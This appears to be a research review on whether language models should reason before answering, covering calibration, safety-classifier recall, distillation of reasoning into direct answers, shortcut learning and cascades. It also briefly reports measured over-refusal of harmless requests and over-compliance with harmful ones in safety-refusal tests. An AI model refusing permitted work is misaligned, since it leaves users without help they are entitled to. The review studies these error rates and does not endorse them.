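In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) use tests on models that read images to explain the rise in confidence. Once a chain of thought reaches a conclusion, the answer is already in the text, so the model can predict what comes next with near certainty. The probability of the label then mostly reflects agreement with the model's own reasoning, whether or not that reasoning is right.

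To test this, they took 3,900 answers by Qwen3-VL-8B, hid every mention of the final answer in the reasoning, and recalculated the probability of the same answer. They measured how well these probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is random:

| Condition | Ranking quality |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 |
| Reasoning | 0.141 |
| Reasoning with the answer hidden | 0.475 |
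| Reasoning with the same number of random tokens hidden | 0.210 |

Hiding the answer restored nearly all of the loss. The length of the reasoning was not responsible, because longer chains went with lower confidence.

Training can add to the problem. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, point out that developers usually reward a reasoning model for each correct answer. Suppose the evidence leaves a 70% chance that a message is unsafe, and the model answers "unsafe" with probability u. Its expected reward is

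0.7u + 0.3(1 − u) = 0.3 + 0.4u

which is highest at u = 1. The reward therefore favours complete certainty even though the evidence supports only 70%. A penalty on the squared error of the probability works differently. Its expected value is 0.7(1 − u)² + 0.3u², which is lowest at u = 0.7.

Gao and colleagues trained four small models with a rule of the second type, applied to the probabilities after each chain of thought. With the error rate held at 20%, these models could answer 12 to 38 percentage points more of a set of difficult exam questions than models trained with the usual reward. But when the models checked answers to mathematics problems, the ranking sometimes improved while overall accuracy fell. General models that reasoned only because they were prompted to also produced extreme scores, so reward training cannot be the only cause.

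### Confidence stated in words

Developers of commercial models often don't provide label probabilities, but users can still ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Chegini and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on safety detection with QwQ-32B, using one prompt to get both a label and a confidence rating. The table gives recall at a 1% false positive rate, in per cent.

| Source of the score | Direct | Reasoned |
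|---|---|---|
| Label probability | 30.6 | 16.8 |
| Stated confidence | 10.0 | 15.5 |

Reasoning improved stated confidence and worsened label probabilities, but the best result in the table still came from the label probabilities of direct answers. The two kinds of score ranked cases similarly overall, with rank correlations above 0.8. Stated confidence fails under strict limits on false alarms because models use only a few round numbers. If 3% of the safe messages receive "unsafe, 95", any threshold must flag all of them or none. On several test sets, recall from stated confidence was zero.

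The wording of the prompt also matters. The researchers told the models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least a certain percentage sure. With a 90% requirement, recall with reasoning on ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, rose from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think, another reasoning model. Direct answers gained less from the instruction but still did better overall.

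### Averaging the two scores

A simple remedy is to run the model with and without reasoning and average the two scores. The safe input above scored 0.09 before reasoning and 0.99 after, so its average would be 0.54. An unsafe input with scores of 0.80 and 0.99 would average 0.90, so averaging would separate the two inputs even though they score the same after reasoning.

When reasoned scores are all close to 0 or 1, the average of the direct and reasoned scores is about half the direct score, plus half a point if reasoning flagged the case. Every flagged case therefore ranks above every cleared one, and the direct score sets the order within each group. The average keeps reasoning's corrections and restores the finer distinctions that reasoning erases.

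On hallucination detection with QwQ-32B, Chegini and colleagues found that averaging the two modes matched or beat the better mode on nearly every measure. On CovidQA, the average caught 79.2% of unsupported answers at the 1% limit, more than either mode alone. The benefit was less consistent on safety detection, where the average had slightly higher recall than direct answers for three of the five general models and lower recall for the other two. For Qwen2.5-32B, averaging raised accuracy by 1.7 points over direct answers but lowered recall by 3.1 points.

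Averaging saves no money, because every case needs a full chain of thought as well as a direct answer. A cascade would be cheaper because it uses reasoning on only some cases.

### Tests on newer models

Two studies from 2026 report the same loss of recall. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, compared a small classifier that outputs only a label with GuardReasoner-1B, a safety model that reasons first. At a 1% false positive rate, the small classifier caught 44.8% of harmful cases and the reasoning model caught 10.1%. The two models have different architectures, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. When Na trained one base model with and without reasoning, the average scores were almost the same (81.35 against 81.42), but that comparison did not cover strict thresholds.

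A follow-up, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026), tested models that also read images. The reasoning model gave 99.8% of cases a score of almost exactly 0 or 1, which left virtually no room to adjust the threshold. The two papers' results are not fully independent, because Na's models and the fine-tuned model in *Reasoning's Razor* all learned from data by the developers of GuardReasoner. The reasoning examples in that data argue for verdicts that the developers already knew.

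There is less evidence on commercial models. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) tested Gemini, Claude and GPT models on spotting attempts to manipulate an AI system. Thinking lowered every model's F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms. But the test used only one threshold, 0.5, so it does not show what happens when false alarms must be rare.

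Reasoning can also just reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) examined models that decide whether to refuse a user's request. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B and two others tended to comply with too many harmful requests, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse too many harmless ones. No model consistently improved on both. Counting only one kind of error could make such a shift look like a real gain or loss.

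Newer models may also lack the advantage that direct answers had in these tests. As the first section mentioned, Gemma-4-31B was almost certain of most of its direct answers. If a model's direct scores are that extreme, removing the reasoning may not recover much recall. An organisation would need to check how its own model's scores are spread before setting a strict threshold.

### Whether confidence matches accuracy

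A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If it is 90% sure of each of 100 answers, about 90 should be correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. If only 70 of those 100 answers were right, the gap for that group would be 0.20. A well-calibrated model may still fail to rank its answers by how likely they are to be right. A model that is right 75% of the time and always states 75% has an ECE of zero, but you can't use its confidence to choose which answers to check.

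*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained to reason stated their confidence more accurately than ordinary models in 33 of 36 comparisons. On the factual questions in TriviaQA, a reasoning version of Qwen2.5-32B had an expected calibration error of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the ordinary version (lower is better), with almost the same accuracy. The improvement seems to come from trying alternatives and going back over earlier steps, because calibration worsened when the researchers removed those parts of the reasoning.

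But the ordinary models in this study also reasoned step by step, so it compares long reasoning with short reasoning and gives little evidence about direct answers. The one comparison within a single model, Qwen3 with thinking on and off, is also doubtful because its figures with thinking on are identical on every measure to those of QwQ, a different model, which suggests a copying error.

Comparisons of different amounts of reasoning give mixed results. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the average squared error of GPT-5's stated confidence was 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort, where lower is better. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked models to give a range for an unknown quantity, and more reasoning effort did not reliably change how often the range contained the true value. *Don't Think Twice!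 Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) found that longer reasoning made models more overconfident on a task close to judgement, assessing how confident experts were in statements about climate and health. On this task, models reached 89.3% accuracy when they could search for evidence, against 48.7% when they only thought for longer.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) suggests a partial explanation. Deeper reasoning increased overconfidence most on tasks where it did not make the answers more accurate. On this view, reasoning makes a model more confident whether or not it makes the model more accurate. This makes overconfidence a risk on judgement-heavy tasks, where reasoning often improves accuracy only slightly.

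This pattern does not always hold, though. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared the confidence of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 before and after they solved a problem. Confidence was often better calibrated afterwards, but for Claude on logic problems, where reasoning usually helps, calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.341 to 0.472 and AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. According to *CALIBER* (2026), confidence before reasoning measures the chance that the model can solve the problem at all, while confidence afterwards measures the chance that this particular answer is right.

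Agreement between repeated answers may be a safer guide to confidence than the answer's probability. Welch and colleagues had each model answer ten times and measured agreement as the share of answers that matched the most common one. With a thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B, the ranking quality of agreement on visual mathematics rose from 0.345 to 0.767, while that of the answer's probability fell from 0.432 to 0.011. However, agreement became a worse guide on recognising breeds of cats and dogs, and it requires ten chains of thought per case.

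### Choosing a threshold for triage

If a classifier's scores are calibrated, the costs of the two errors determine the best threshold. Suppose a missed case costs M and a false alarm costs F. Flagging a case with score p is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, so the threshold should be

F / (F + M)

If wrongly blocking a message is nine times as bad as letting a harmful one through, the threshold is 9/10, or 0.9. In triage, missing a serious case is usually worse than a false alarm. If missing a heart attack is 50 times as bad as seeing a patient with indigestion too soon, the threshold is 1/51, or about 0.02.

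The fall in recall at a 1% false positive rate is therefore a weak argument against reasoning in triage, where a department would normally accept more false alarms. At a 15% false positive rate, QwQ-32B's recall on hallucination detection was 84.8% with reasoning and 77.4% without. If those rates carried over to 1,000 patients, 100 of them urgent, the model would flag 135 patients unnecessarily either way, but it would miss 15 urgent patients with reasoning and 23 without. On safety detection, however, the five general models did no better with reasoning even at 15%, so accepting more false alarms does not guarantee that reasoning will help.

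Reasoning could also make a triage model miss urgent patients, because it pushes the scores of some truly positive cases towards zero. If the model wrongly concludes that the diabetic patient has ordinary indigestion, his score for "urgent" might fall from 0.15 to 0.001, and even a threshold of 0.02 would miss him. *Reasoning's Razor* does not measure how often this happens, because its tests limit false alarms and compare recall. A triage test should instead require a recall of, say, 95% and compare how many patients each mode flags unnecessarily. It would need several hundred urgent patients, since with only 100, five cases would determine the threshold.

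Some emergency department decisions do need few false alarms. If software automatically summons a cardiac team, each false alarm takes specialists away from other patients, and a nurse is still there to catch cases the software misses. For that decision, the direct score or the average of the direct and reasoned scores is a better starting point than the reasoned score alone.

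## Can reasoning be trained into immediate answers?

Developers can train a model to immediately give some verdicts it once needed reasoning to reach. This has worked for grading other models' answers and for ignoring misleading opinions, but the simplest version failed on school mathematics. The methods differ mainly in what the model sees during training, which can be a slower method's verdicts, reasoning that is gradually removed, reasoning alongside the verdict, or expert labels alone. With any of these methods, the model may learn a shortcut that works on familiar cases but fails elsewhere.

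### Copying the verdicts of a slower method

A model can act as its own teacher. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, tried this with Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta:

1. Run a slow method, such as a chain of thought, on cases without known answers. Keep the verdicts and throw away the reasoning.
2. Filter out inconsistent cases. Either run the method several times and keep the majority verdict, or change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options, and drop the case if the verdict changes.
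3. Fine-tune the model, which means adjusting its weights with further training, to give the remaining verdicts directly.

Suppose an insurer runs eight chains of thought on the laptop claim, and six end in approval and two in denial. The training example then has the claim and the policy as input and the word "approve" as output. It leaves out the reasoning, so the model has to learn its own way of getting from the claim to the verdict. If six of the eight chains had wrongly ended in denial because of the open cup, the output would be "deny", because the filter checks only whether the verdicts agree.

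The table gives the percentage of correct answers or, for judging, the percentage of verdicts that matched people's.

| Task | Before training | Slow method | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a misleading opinion in the prompt | 51.6 | 76.0 | 81.3 |
| The same kind of question without the opinion | 73.8 | 69.3 | 78.6 |
| Judging answers, same source as the training data | 32.0 | 49.1 | 58.4 |
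| Judging answers, different source (MT-bench) | 28.1 | 64.5 | 72.4 |
| Joining the last letters of words | 30.0 | 44.5 | 98.0 |
| Following coin flips | 56.1 | 77.2 | 75.7 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 7.6 | 52.8 | 7.1 |

For questions that included a misleading opinion, the slow method was to rewrite the question without the opinion and then answer it. For judging, it was to list criteria, score the answers on each and average the scores, which took about 2,100 tokens. The trained judge needed four tokens, so its verdicts are direct answers. On the opinion questions, the trained model still wrote 56 tokens on average, so that result is weaker evidence about immediate answers.

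Much of the judge's improvement came from being less swayed by the order of the answers. Before training, Llama changed its verdict on 80.9% of MT-bench pairs when the two answers were swapped, compared with 9.1% afterwards. The training examples taught it to ignore order because the filter had kept only pairs on which the order made no difference. The trained judge also matched people's verdicts more often than GPT-4 did when answering directly (68.1% for GPT-4), and almost as often as GPT-4 did with a chain of thought (73.8%).

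On the letters task, the slow method's verdicts were right 44.5% of the time, but the model trained on those verdicts reached 98.0%, or 87.5% without the filter. The correct verdicts all followed one simple rule, while the mistakes probably followed none, so the rule was easier to learn. Repeated training on consistent answers also helped by itself. Training the model on its own filtered direct answers, without the slow method, raised accuracy from 30.0% to 69.5%.

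So noisy verdicts probably don't fully explain the failure in mathematics, where 56.8% of the 7,461 training answers were right. Each of those problems needs its own series of calculations, and the model had to infer them from the final number alone. It would also have had to fit those calculations into its layers, the limit described in the second section.

The filter is a drawback for judgement-heavy tasks because it removes borderline cases. The slow judging method contradicted itself on 30.4% of the test pairs from the same source as the training data, so the filter probably discarded a similar share of the training pairs. An insurer that did the same would train its model on clear claims and then use it on unclear ones too. Soft labels could keep the unclear claims in, because, as Roitman explains, a model can learn from its teacher's probabilities instead of a single verdict. With six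 of eight votes for approval, the laptop claim would be labelled 0.75 for approval and 0.25 for denial, which would also teach the model that the claim is close.

### Removing the reasoning a step at a time

Deng, Choi and Shieber introduced a more gradual method in 2024. A model first learns to write a full chain of thought. It then trains on examples with more and more of the steps missing, until only the answer is left. For the laptop claim, the text that the model learns to write might shrink like this:

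- "She reported the damage in time. The spill was sudden. An open cup is normal in a café. Approve."
- "The spill was sudden. An open cup is normal in a café. Approve."
- "An open cup is normal in a café. Approve."
- "Approve."

In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) proved that reasoning can be trained into immediate answers on parity, a problem that is very hard to learn from answers alone. The model sees a row of bits and has to say whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even, without being told which positions count. If the row is 1 0 1 1 0 and the hidden positions are the first, third and fourth, they hold three ones, so the answer is "odd". The chain of thought gives the result after each hidden position, in this case odd, even, odd.

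Answers alone give the model almost nothing to learn from, because a guess with even one wrong position matches the true answer only half the time, the same as a guess with every position wrong. There are about 5.2 million possible sets of 12 hidden positions among 25 bits. The chain of thought lets the model find the positions one at a time, because each step depends only on the previous step and one new position.

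In the proof, a simplified one-layer transformer first learns the whole chain of reasoning, then drops one step at each stage of training. Training time grows only polynomially with the number of bits, and the final model immediately gives the right answer for every possible input. An important simplification is that the researchers built the odd/even function into the model, so it had to learn only which bits to add. The proof still helps to explain the failure on school mathematics, because a single layer can compute parity, yet training on answers alone hardly teaches it to do so.

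Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, proved a similar result for models with several layers and shortened the training. They arranged the calculation as a tree, in which the model combines pairs of bits, then pairs of results, and so on. Each training stage removes a whole level of the tree, so 16 hidden positions take four stages instead of the 15 needed to remove one step at a time. Here too, the researchers gave the model the function that combines two bits.

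Tsilivis and colleagues also ran experiments in which the model had to learn the basic operation itself. Small four-layer transformers worked through 15 to 25 steps, either keeping a running total that wraps round at a fixed number, as a clock does at 12, or tracking rearrangements of three objects, much like the ball-swapping puzzle in the second section. Training on answers alone failed, but gradually removing the reasoning steps during training often produced models that answered new cases perfectly, as long as those cases resembled the training ones.

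The models that answered directly did much worse on unfamiliar cases than the ones that wrote out the steps. The researchers created these cases by skewing the totals of the input numbers. They trained each kind of model 30 times and counted the runs that exceeded 95% accuracy. Models that wrote out the steps passed this threshold almost as often on the skewed inputs as on the usual ones, while models that answered directly passed it far less often on the skewed inputs. In the examples the researchers plotted, accuracy on unfamiliar inputs fell steadily as they removed more steps. They suspect that without the steps, one layer has to combine many numbers at once, and that it learns to do this reliably only for the mixtures it has seen.

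The internalised models do not seem to run the old steps one after another in their layers. For a fixed number of weights, wide models learned better than deep ones, even when the deep ones had a layer for every step. Totals that wrap round at 14, 15 or 16 were also easier to internalise than totals that wrap at the prime numbers 11 or 13. A model can track a total that wraps at 15 as two independent totals, one wrapping at 3 and one at 5, but it can't split a total that wraps at 13. Tsilivis and colleagues speculate that calculations are easier to internalise the more they split into parallel parts. If they are right, weighing evidence would be easier to internalise because it needs few steps in sequence, but neither paper tested a judgement.

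A fixed schedule may also be unnecessary. In another experiment, the researchers mixed reasoning chains of every length in one training set and told the model how long its answer should be. The same model learned both to answer immediately and to write out the whole chain.

### Training on the verdict and the reasoning together

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation*, kept the reasoning for the whole of training and dropped it only when the model was in use. They gave each model two outputs, or heads, on top of the same layers. The classification head reads the hidden state at the last token of the case and gives a verdict. The reasoning head predicts text, one token at a time, like an ordinary language model. Training reduces a weighted sum of the two heads' errors:

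total loss = β × verdict loss + α × reasoning loss

The verdict loss is the average of −ln p(correct verdict) over the cases. The reasoning loss is the average of −ln p(correct next token) over the tokens in the case, a written explanation and the label.

Suppose approval is the correct verdict on the laptop claim, and the model gives it a probability of 0.6. The verdict loss is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. The explanation might read: "The spill happened in a moment, and people in cafés often keep a drink beside a laptop." If the average loss over this text is 1.2 and both weights are 1, the total loss is 1.71. Training lowers both losses by adjusting the layers they share. The classification head can't copy its verdict from the explanation, because it uses the hidden state from before the explanation begins.

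The researchers tested four models with 3 to 8 billion weights on seven language-understanding tasks. The table shows the gain, in points, over the same model with only a classification head. Gains are in accuracy, except in the fourth row, which uses the F1 score.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a yes/no question about a passage | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
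| Decide whether a text commits its author to a claim | 4.8 | 2.4 | −1.6 | 0.4 |
| Choose the likelier cause or effect | 1.6 | −0.6 | 17.0 | 0.4 |
| Check an answer against several sentences | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Decide whether one text implies another | 0.8 | 0.0 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Decide whether a word has the same sense twice | −0.2 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 |
| Decide whom a pronoun refers to | −0.4 | 0.7 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
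| Average, as reported | 1.2 | 1.1 | 4.2 | 0.6 |

The average gain is about one point for three of the four models. The fourth, Llama-3.2-3B, gained 4.2 points on average, but more than half of that came from the cause and effect test. Some test sets are also small, so the 4.8-point gain in the second row is 12 cases out of 250. The researchers trained each model only once, so they could not measure how much the scores vary by chance.

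The content of the explanations mattered. When the researchers attached each explanation to the wrong case, the average for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 87.5 to 82.5. When the second part of the loss used labels but no explanations, the average was 86.0, slightly below the plain classifier's 86.3.

The trained models handled 96 to 142 times as many cases per second as the same models did when writing out their reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, handled 415 cases per second instead of 4.1. This speed comes from skipping the written reasoning, so a plain classifier is just as fast. The versions that reasoned in writing were also less accurate here. The two models with 8 billion weights averaged 71.7 and 78.1 with written reasoning and about 86 as plain classifiers.

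Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the explanations, and its prompt included the correct label, so it would have argued for a mistaken label too. If an assessor had wrongly denied the laptop claim, the model would have learned from a fluent paragraph defending the denial. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested such explanations on models that learn to write out their reasoning. Showing the teacher the answer lowered scores on competition mathematics by 16.2 points, mainly because many of the teacher's chains of thought stated the answer early and then justified it. Telling the teacher to derive the answer first recovered about two-thirds of the loss. The harm may be smaller in a dual-head model, which never uses its written reasoning, but Xu and colleagues did not test explanations from a teacher that hadn't seen the label.

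### Learning from expert labels

The simplest method trains the model on past cases and the experts' verdicts, without any reasoning. The model learns to give each verdict a high probability, using only the verdict loss. For the laptop claim, the training example is the file and the assessor's decision, "approve". That label would be the same even if half the company's assessors would have denied the claim.

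Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*, applied this to about 117,000 visits to a children's emergency department in the United States. Qwen2.5-7B first summarised each record briefly, and the researchers then trained it to predict from the summary the urgency level that the triage nurse had assigned. They tested it on 353 other visits. The table shows the percentage of visits on which each model disagreed with the nurse.

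| Model | All disagreements | Rated less urgent | Rated more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 51.7 | 20.7 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 25.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 57.0 | 7.4 | 49.6 |
| BERT, after training | 29.3 | 12.2 | 17.1 |

Training halved the disagreements, and the amount of data mattered a lot. Disagreement was 42.3% after 2,000 examples, 35.5% after 10,000, and 25.9% only after roughly 70,000 to 80,000. The model's general ability mattered less. BERT, a much smaller model from 2018, came within 3.4 points, or 12 children. Disagreement rose to about 43% when several copies of the trained model deliberated by taking different roles, sharing their reasons and voting.

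The trained model agreed with nurses far more often than GPT-4o did, but it is not clearly safer. GPT-4o mostly erred by rating children as too urgent. The trained model rated a level-2 child as less urgent (level 3, 4 or 5) in 6.3% of all visits, compared with 2.3% for GPT-4o. A department more concerned about missed emergencies than overcrowding would have to adjust the trained model's threshold before using it.

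The 25.9% may also be close to the best result possible with these labels. The trained model agreed with the nurse on 74% of the whole test set, and physicians who reviewed the first 100 test cases also agreed with the nurse on 74%. It isn't clear who is right when they differ.

Special designs for fast decisions seem to add little beyond what good labels and a good base model provide. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviews 28 papers that appeared within nine days of Jev's release, several of them about open imitations. In one of the 28, Yu and Yao found that a dedicated decision head was no more accurate than the ordinary probabilities of the answer tokens, given the same base model and training data. In another, researchers trained a model with 0.6 billion weights using rewards for well-calibrated probabilities, the approach TypeSafe says it used for Jev. The model's score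 rose by about eight points but stayed below those of larger models with no such training. TypeSafe has not published Jev's training data or its exact reward.

### Models that learn a shortcut

Training a model on verdicts alone rewards it for using any cue that predicts them. In *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, for example, Maltoni and Ferrara (2025, revised 2026) trained a two-layer transformer on puzzles that each gave five rules, such as "A implies B", and asked whether another rule followed from them. The model learned to answer yes or no from 36,864 examples, without any chain of thought. When the researchers examined it, they found that it was counting the different letters in the puzzle, and they saw no sign that it followed the rules.

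The count worked because every "yes" puzzle was a complete chain from A to B to C to D to E to F, which uses six letters. They made the "no" puzzles by replacing a letter to break the chain, which brought in a seventh. After they removed this difference, even a six-layer model with 150,000 examples memorised its training puzzles and did little better than guessing on new ones. But when they also trained on the steps, in the runs that succeeded, a two-layer model learned the rules from 3,072 examples and solved nearly all the new puzzles.

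Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, found another shortcut in arithmetic. They trained a small model to directly solve problems such as a = 3 + 4, b = a − 2, c = b + 6. When the lines always came in the order of calculation, the model was right on every problem with up to five steps and on 99% of those with six, although it had never trained on six. When the researchers shuffled the lines, the model just added and subtracted the numbers without tracking the variables. This works in the example, because 3 + 4 − 2 + 6 gives 11 in any order, but it fails when a line subtracts a variable, as in b = 10 − a. Large commercial models had the same weakness when they answered without written steps. It may therefore be easier to train a model to give immediate verdicts on a standard claim form than on a folder of letters, where the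 facts come in a different order each time.

A shortcut in real claims could look harmless for a long time. Suppose an insurer trains a model on 1,000 past laptop claims, and the word "corrosion" appears in 90 of the 100 that deserved denial and 45 of the 900 that deserved approval. A model that denies every claim containing the word is right on 945 claims, and it will score about as well on any test set from the same files. Then the repair shop starts routinely noting slight corrosion, and the word appears in 270 of the next 900 valid claims. The model's accuracy falls to 72%, and it wrongly denies all 270 of those claims. The invented laptop claim, with its older corrosion under the keys, would be one of them.

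The triage model shows weak signs of such shortcuts. When it disagreed with the nurse, it tended to give more attention to words such as "home" and "management" and to the names of medicines, though this doesn't prove that the words caused the errors. Removing the vital signs from the summaries raised its disagreement with the nurse only from 25.9% to 29.8%. Aljohani and colleagues present this as robustness to missing information, but it could also mean that the model makes little use of the vital signs, which the Emergency Severity Index treats as a reason to move a patient up to level 2.

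Commercial models may rely on similar rules of thumb. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) tested Jev on FrozenLake, a game in which a player crosses a frozen grid without falling into holes. Jev almost never moved away from the goal to get around a hole, although a detour is sometimes the only safe route. A Qwen model failed in the same way, so the failure may reflect a general weakness in planning rather than how TypeSafe trained Jev.

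Written reasoning does not rule out shortcuts either. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), researchers planted a signal in the training data that always agreed with the answer, such as whether the answer was at an even or odd position in the chain. When they broke the link, the models that wrote out their reasoning often followed the signal instead of the calculation. Training on the steps helps when they show the model what to compute, but the model can still learn a shortcut from them.

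### When is a trained judgement trustworthy?

Psychologists have asked the same question about people. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who studied skilled professionals such as firefighters, agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's quick judgement. There must be stable links between what the expert can observe and what happens next, and the expert must have practised for a long time with prompt, clear feedback. Kahneman and Klein warned that confidence is not a reliable sign that either condition holds.

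A model trains on far more cases than any nurse sees and receives a correction after each one, so whether it meets the feedback condition depends on whether the labels are right.

Triage meets the first condition fairly well. Sweating and a fast pulse are warning signs in every hospital, although hospitals write their notes differently. The feedback is weaker because nurses often don't learn what happened to a patient after triage, and a model trained on their ratings learns the mistakes they never had the chance to correct. At the children's hospital, nurses routinely rated more than a quarter of level-3 patients as more urgent than they were, and a model can learn that tendency as if it were part of the scale. Labels based on what happened later would be better, and Aljohani and colleagues are preparing such a test. Outcomes can mislead too, because a patient with a heart attack may recover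 well only because the nurse sent him through at once.

Approvals are more mixed. A reporting deadline is a stable cue, but "reasonable care" depends on a company's policy wording and habits, which can change suddenly. Customers also adapt once they learn which phrases succeed. The feedback is one-sided, because a lender sees outcomes only for the loans it approved. Kahneman and Klein describe an extreme case of misleading feedback, in which a physician predicted which patients would develop typhoid by feeling their tongues. He was often right because his unwashed hands carried the infection from one patient to the next. A lender that rejects applicants for clumsy grammar doesn't cause the defaults it predicts, but its records will contain few such applicants who repaid, so a model trained on those records has little chance to learn that the grammar didn't matter.

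Even where both conditions hold, a model may not use the cue its developers intended. In the logic puzzles, the number of letters was a perfectly stable cue and every label was correct, and the model learned to count letters. The cue failed only when the puzzles changed. An insurer can look for such failures by testing the model on claims from years, repair shops or products that weren't in its training data. It can get the missing feedback by having assessors review a random sample of denials without seeing the model's verdict.

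## When should a system answer at once, and when should it reason?

A model reaches the same verdict on most cases with or without reasoning, so reasoning about every case wastes much of the compute it uses. A cascade answers every case directly and reasons about only some of them. It can match the accuracy of always reasoning if it picks the cases where reasoning corrects an error. Current methods pick those cases better than chance, but far from perfectly.

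### Four outcomes for one case

In an invented example, a model judges 100 insurance claims twice, once directly and once after reasoning, and an experienced assessor marks both verdicts.

| | Reasoned answer right | Reasoned answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer right | 76 | 4 |
| Direct answer wrong | 8 | 12 |

Direct answers score 76 + 4 = 80%, and reasoned answers score 76 + 8 = 84%. A system that always chose the right verdict when either was right would score 88%. This is the highest score possible from choosing between them, because both verdicts are wrong on the remaining 12 claims.

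Suppose a direct answer takes one unit of compute and a reasoned one takes 20. Answering every claim directly and then reasoning about a fifth of them would take an average of 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5 units per claim, a quarter of the compute needed to reason about every claim. The accuracy depends on which fifth is chosen. A random fifth would contain, on average, 1.6 of the eight claims that reasoning corrects and 0.8 of the four that it changes from right to wrong, for a score of 80.8%. A fifth that contained six of the eight and two of the four would bring the score to 84%, the same as reasoning about every claim.

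Ding, Yang and Liu (2026), in *ThinkJev*, a system that gets both kinds of answer from one model, report real counts. They ran Qwen3.5-27B both ways on 8,359 decisions with fixed options. Their counts give these percentages:

| Kind of decision | Both right | Only direct right | Only reasoned right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, such as sorting customer requests | 73.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 15.4 |
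| Exam and reasoning questions | 55.2 | 3.7 | 23.2 | 17.9 |
| Multi-step problems and chess | 50.1 | 2.2 | 37.3 | 10.4 |

On the multi-step problems, reasoning corrected 17 answers for each one it made wrong, so a system that always reasons loses little accuracy. On the routine decisions, reasoning corrected 183 answers and made 99 wrong. Always reasoning raised accuracy there by 3.2 percentage points, less than half of the 7.0 points that a system would have gained by reasoning only when it helped. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since the model reasoned only once about each decision. A language model also supplied the reference answers for nearly half of the routine decisions.

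### Signals a chooser can use

The signal that takes the least computation is the score margin, the distance between the direct answer's score and the threshold where the verdict would change. With a threshold of 0.5 and a margin of 0.15, a system accepts direct answers that score below 0.35 or above 0.65 and reasons about the rest. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), a study of filters for harmful text, found that a wider margin takes more computation and misses less harmful text. But on all but one of its data sets, widening the margin from 0.05 to 0.15 barely changed the F1 score. The exception used a threshold of 0.15, and the wider margin sent most of its messages to the slow stage.

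No reasonable margin will catch the errors a model makes with near certainty. Gemma-4-31B was nearly certain on 87% of questions but right on only 73.9% overall (see the first section). Even if all its less certain answers were wrong, at least half of its errors were among the near-certain ones, and a system that reasoned only about the less certain questions would have missed them.

Disagreement between the direct and the reasoned answer is a better warning, but a system can detect it only after reasoning, so it is more useful for deciding which cases a person should check than for deciding when to reason. In the invented example, the two verdicts differ on 12 claims. An assessor who settled those correctly would raise accuracy to 88%, but would not check another 12 claims on which both verdicts are wrong.

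A version that takes less compute is to ask for the direct answer several times, with the options in a different order each time. Ding and colleagues found that reordering changed Qwen3.5-27B's preferred option on 37.5% of decisions. Averaging over the orders raised direct accuracy from 62.2% to 64.2%. But if the same cue always misleads the model, it will give the same wrong answer in every order.

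A system can also predict difficulty from the case alone. This fails on cases that look easy but aren't, such as the diabetic patient who walks in with indigestion and mild pain. Ding and colleagues asked four models whether each decision could be made at a glance, then tested whether the replies or the models' confidence was a better guide to when to reason. On a scale where 0 is choosing at random and 1 is choosing perfectly, the replies scored 0.49 for Qwen3.5-27B and confidence scored 0.44. The replies also did better on two of the other three models and tied on the last. A program trained on word patterns did worse than confidence on all four.

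Confidence is a weak guide to when a model should reason, even when it identifies errors well, because reasoning doesn't fix every error. When Ding and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B reason only if its confidence was low, it reasoned on 97.8% of the chess puzzles, yet reasoning raised accuracy on them only from 40.4% to 45.8%. They wanted the model to reason on at most half of all decisions and stay within 1.5 points of always reasoning. It came within 1.1 points, but it reasoned on 62.4% of decisions and used 81% of the tokens.

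The same settings worked better on JevBench, a set of 231 mostly short business decisions, such as checking whether a request complies with a policy. Answering directly got 207 right, always reasoning got 226, and the cascade got 224 while reasoning about only 29.4% of the decisions. The amount of reasoning a cascade saves therefore depends on how many of its cases need several steps.

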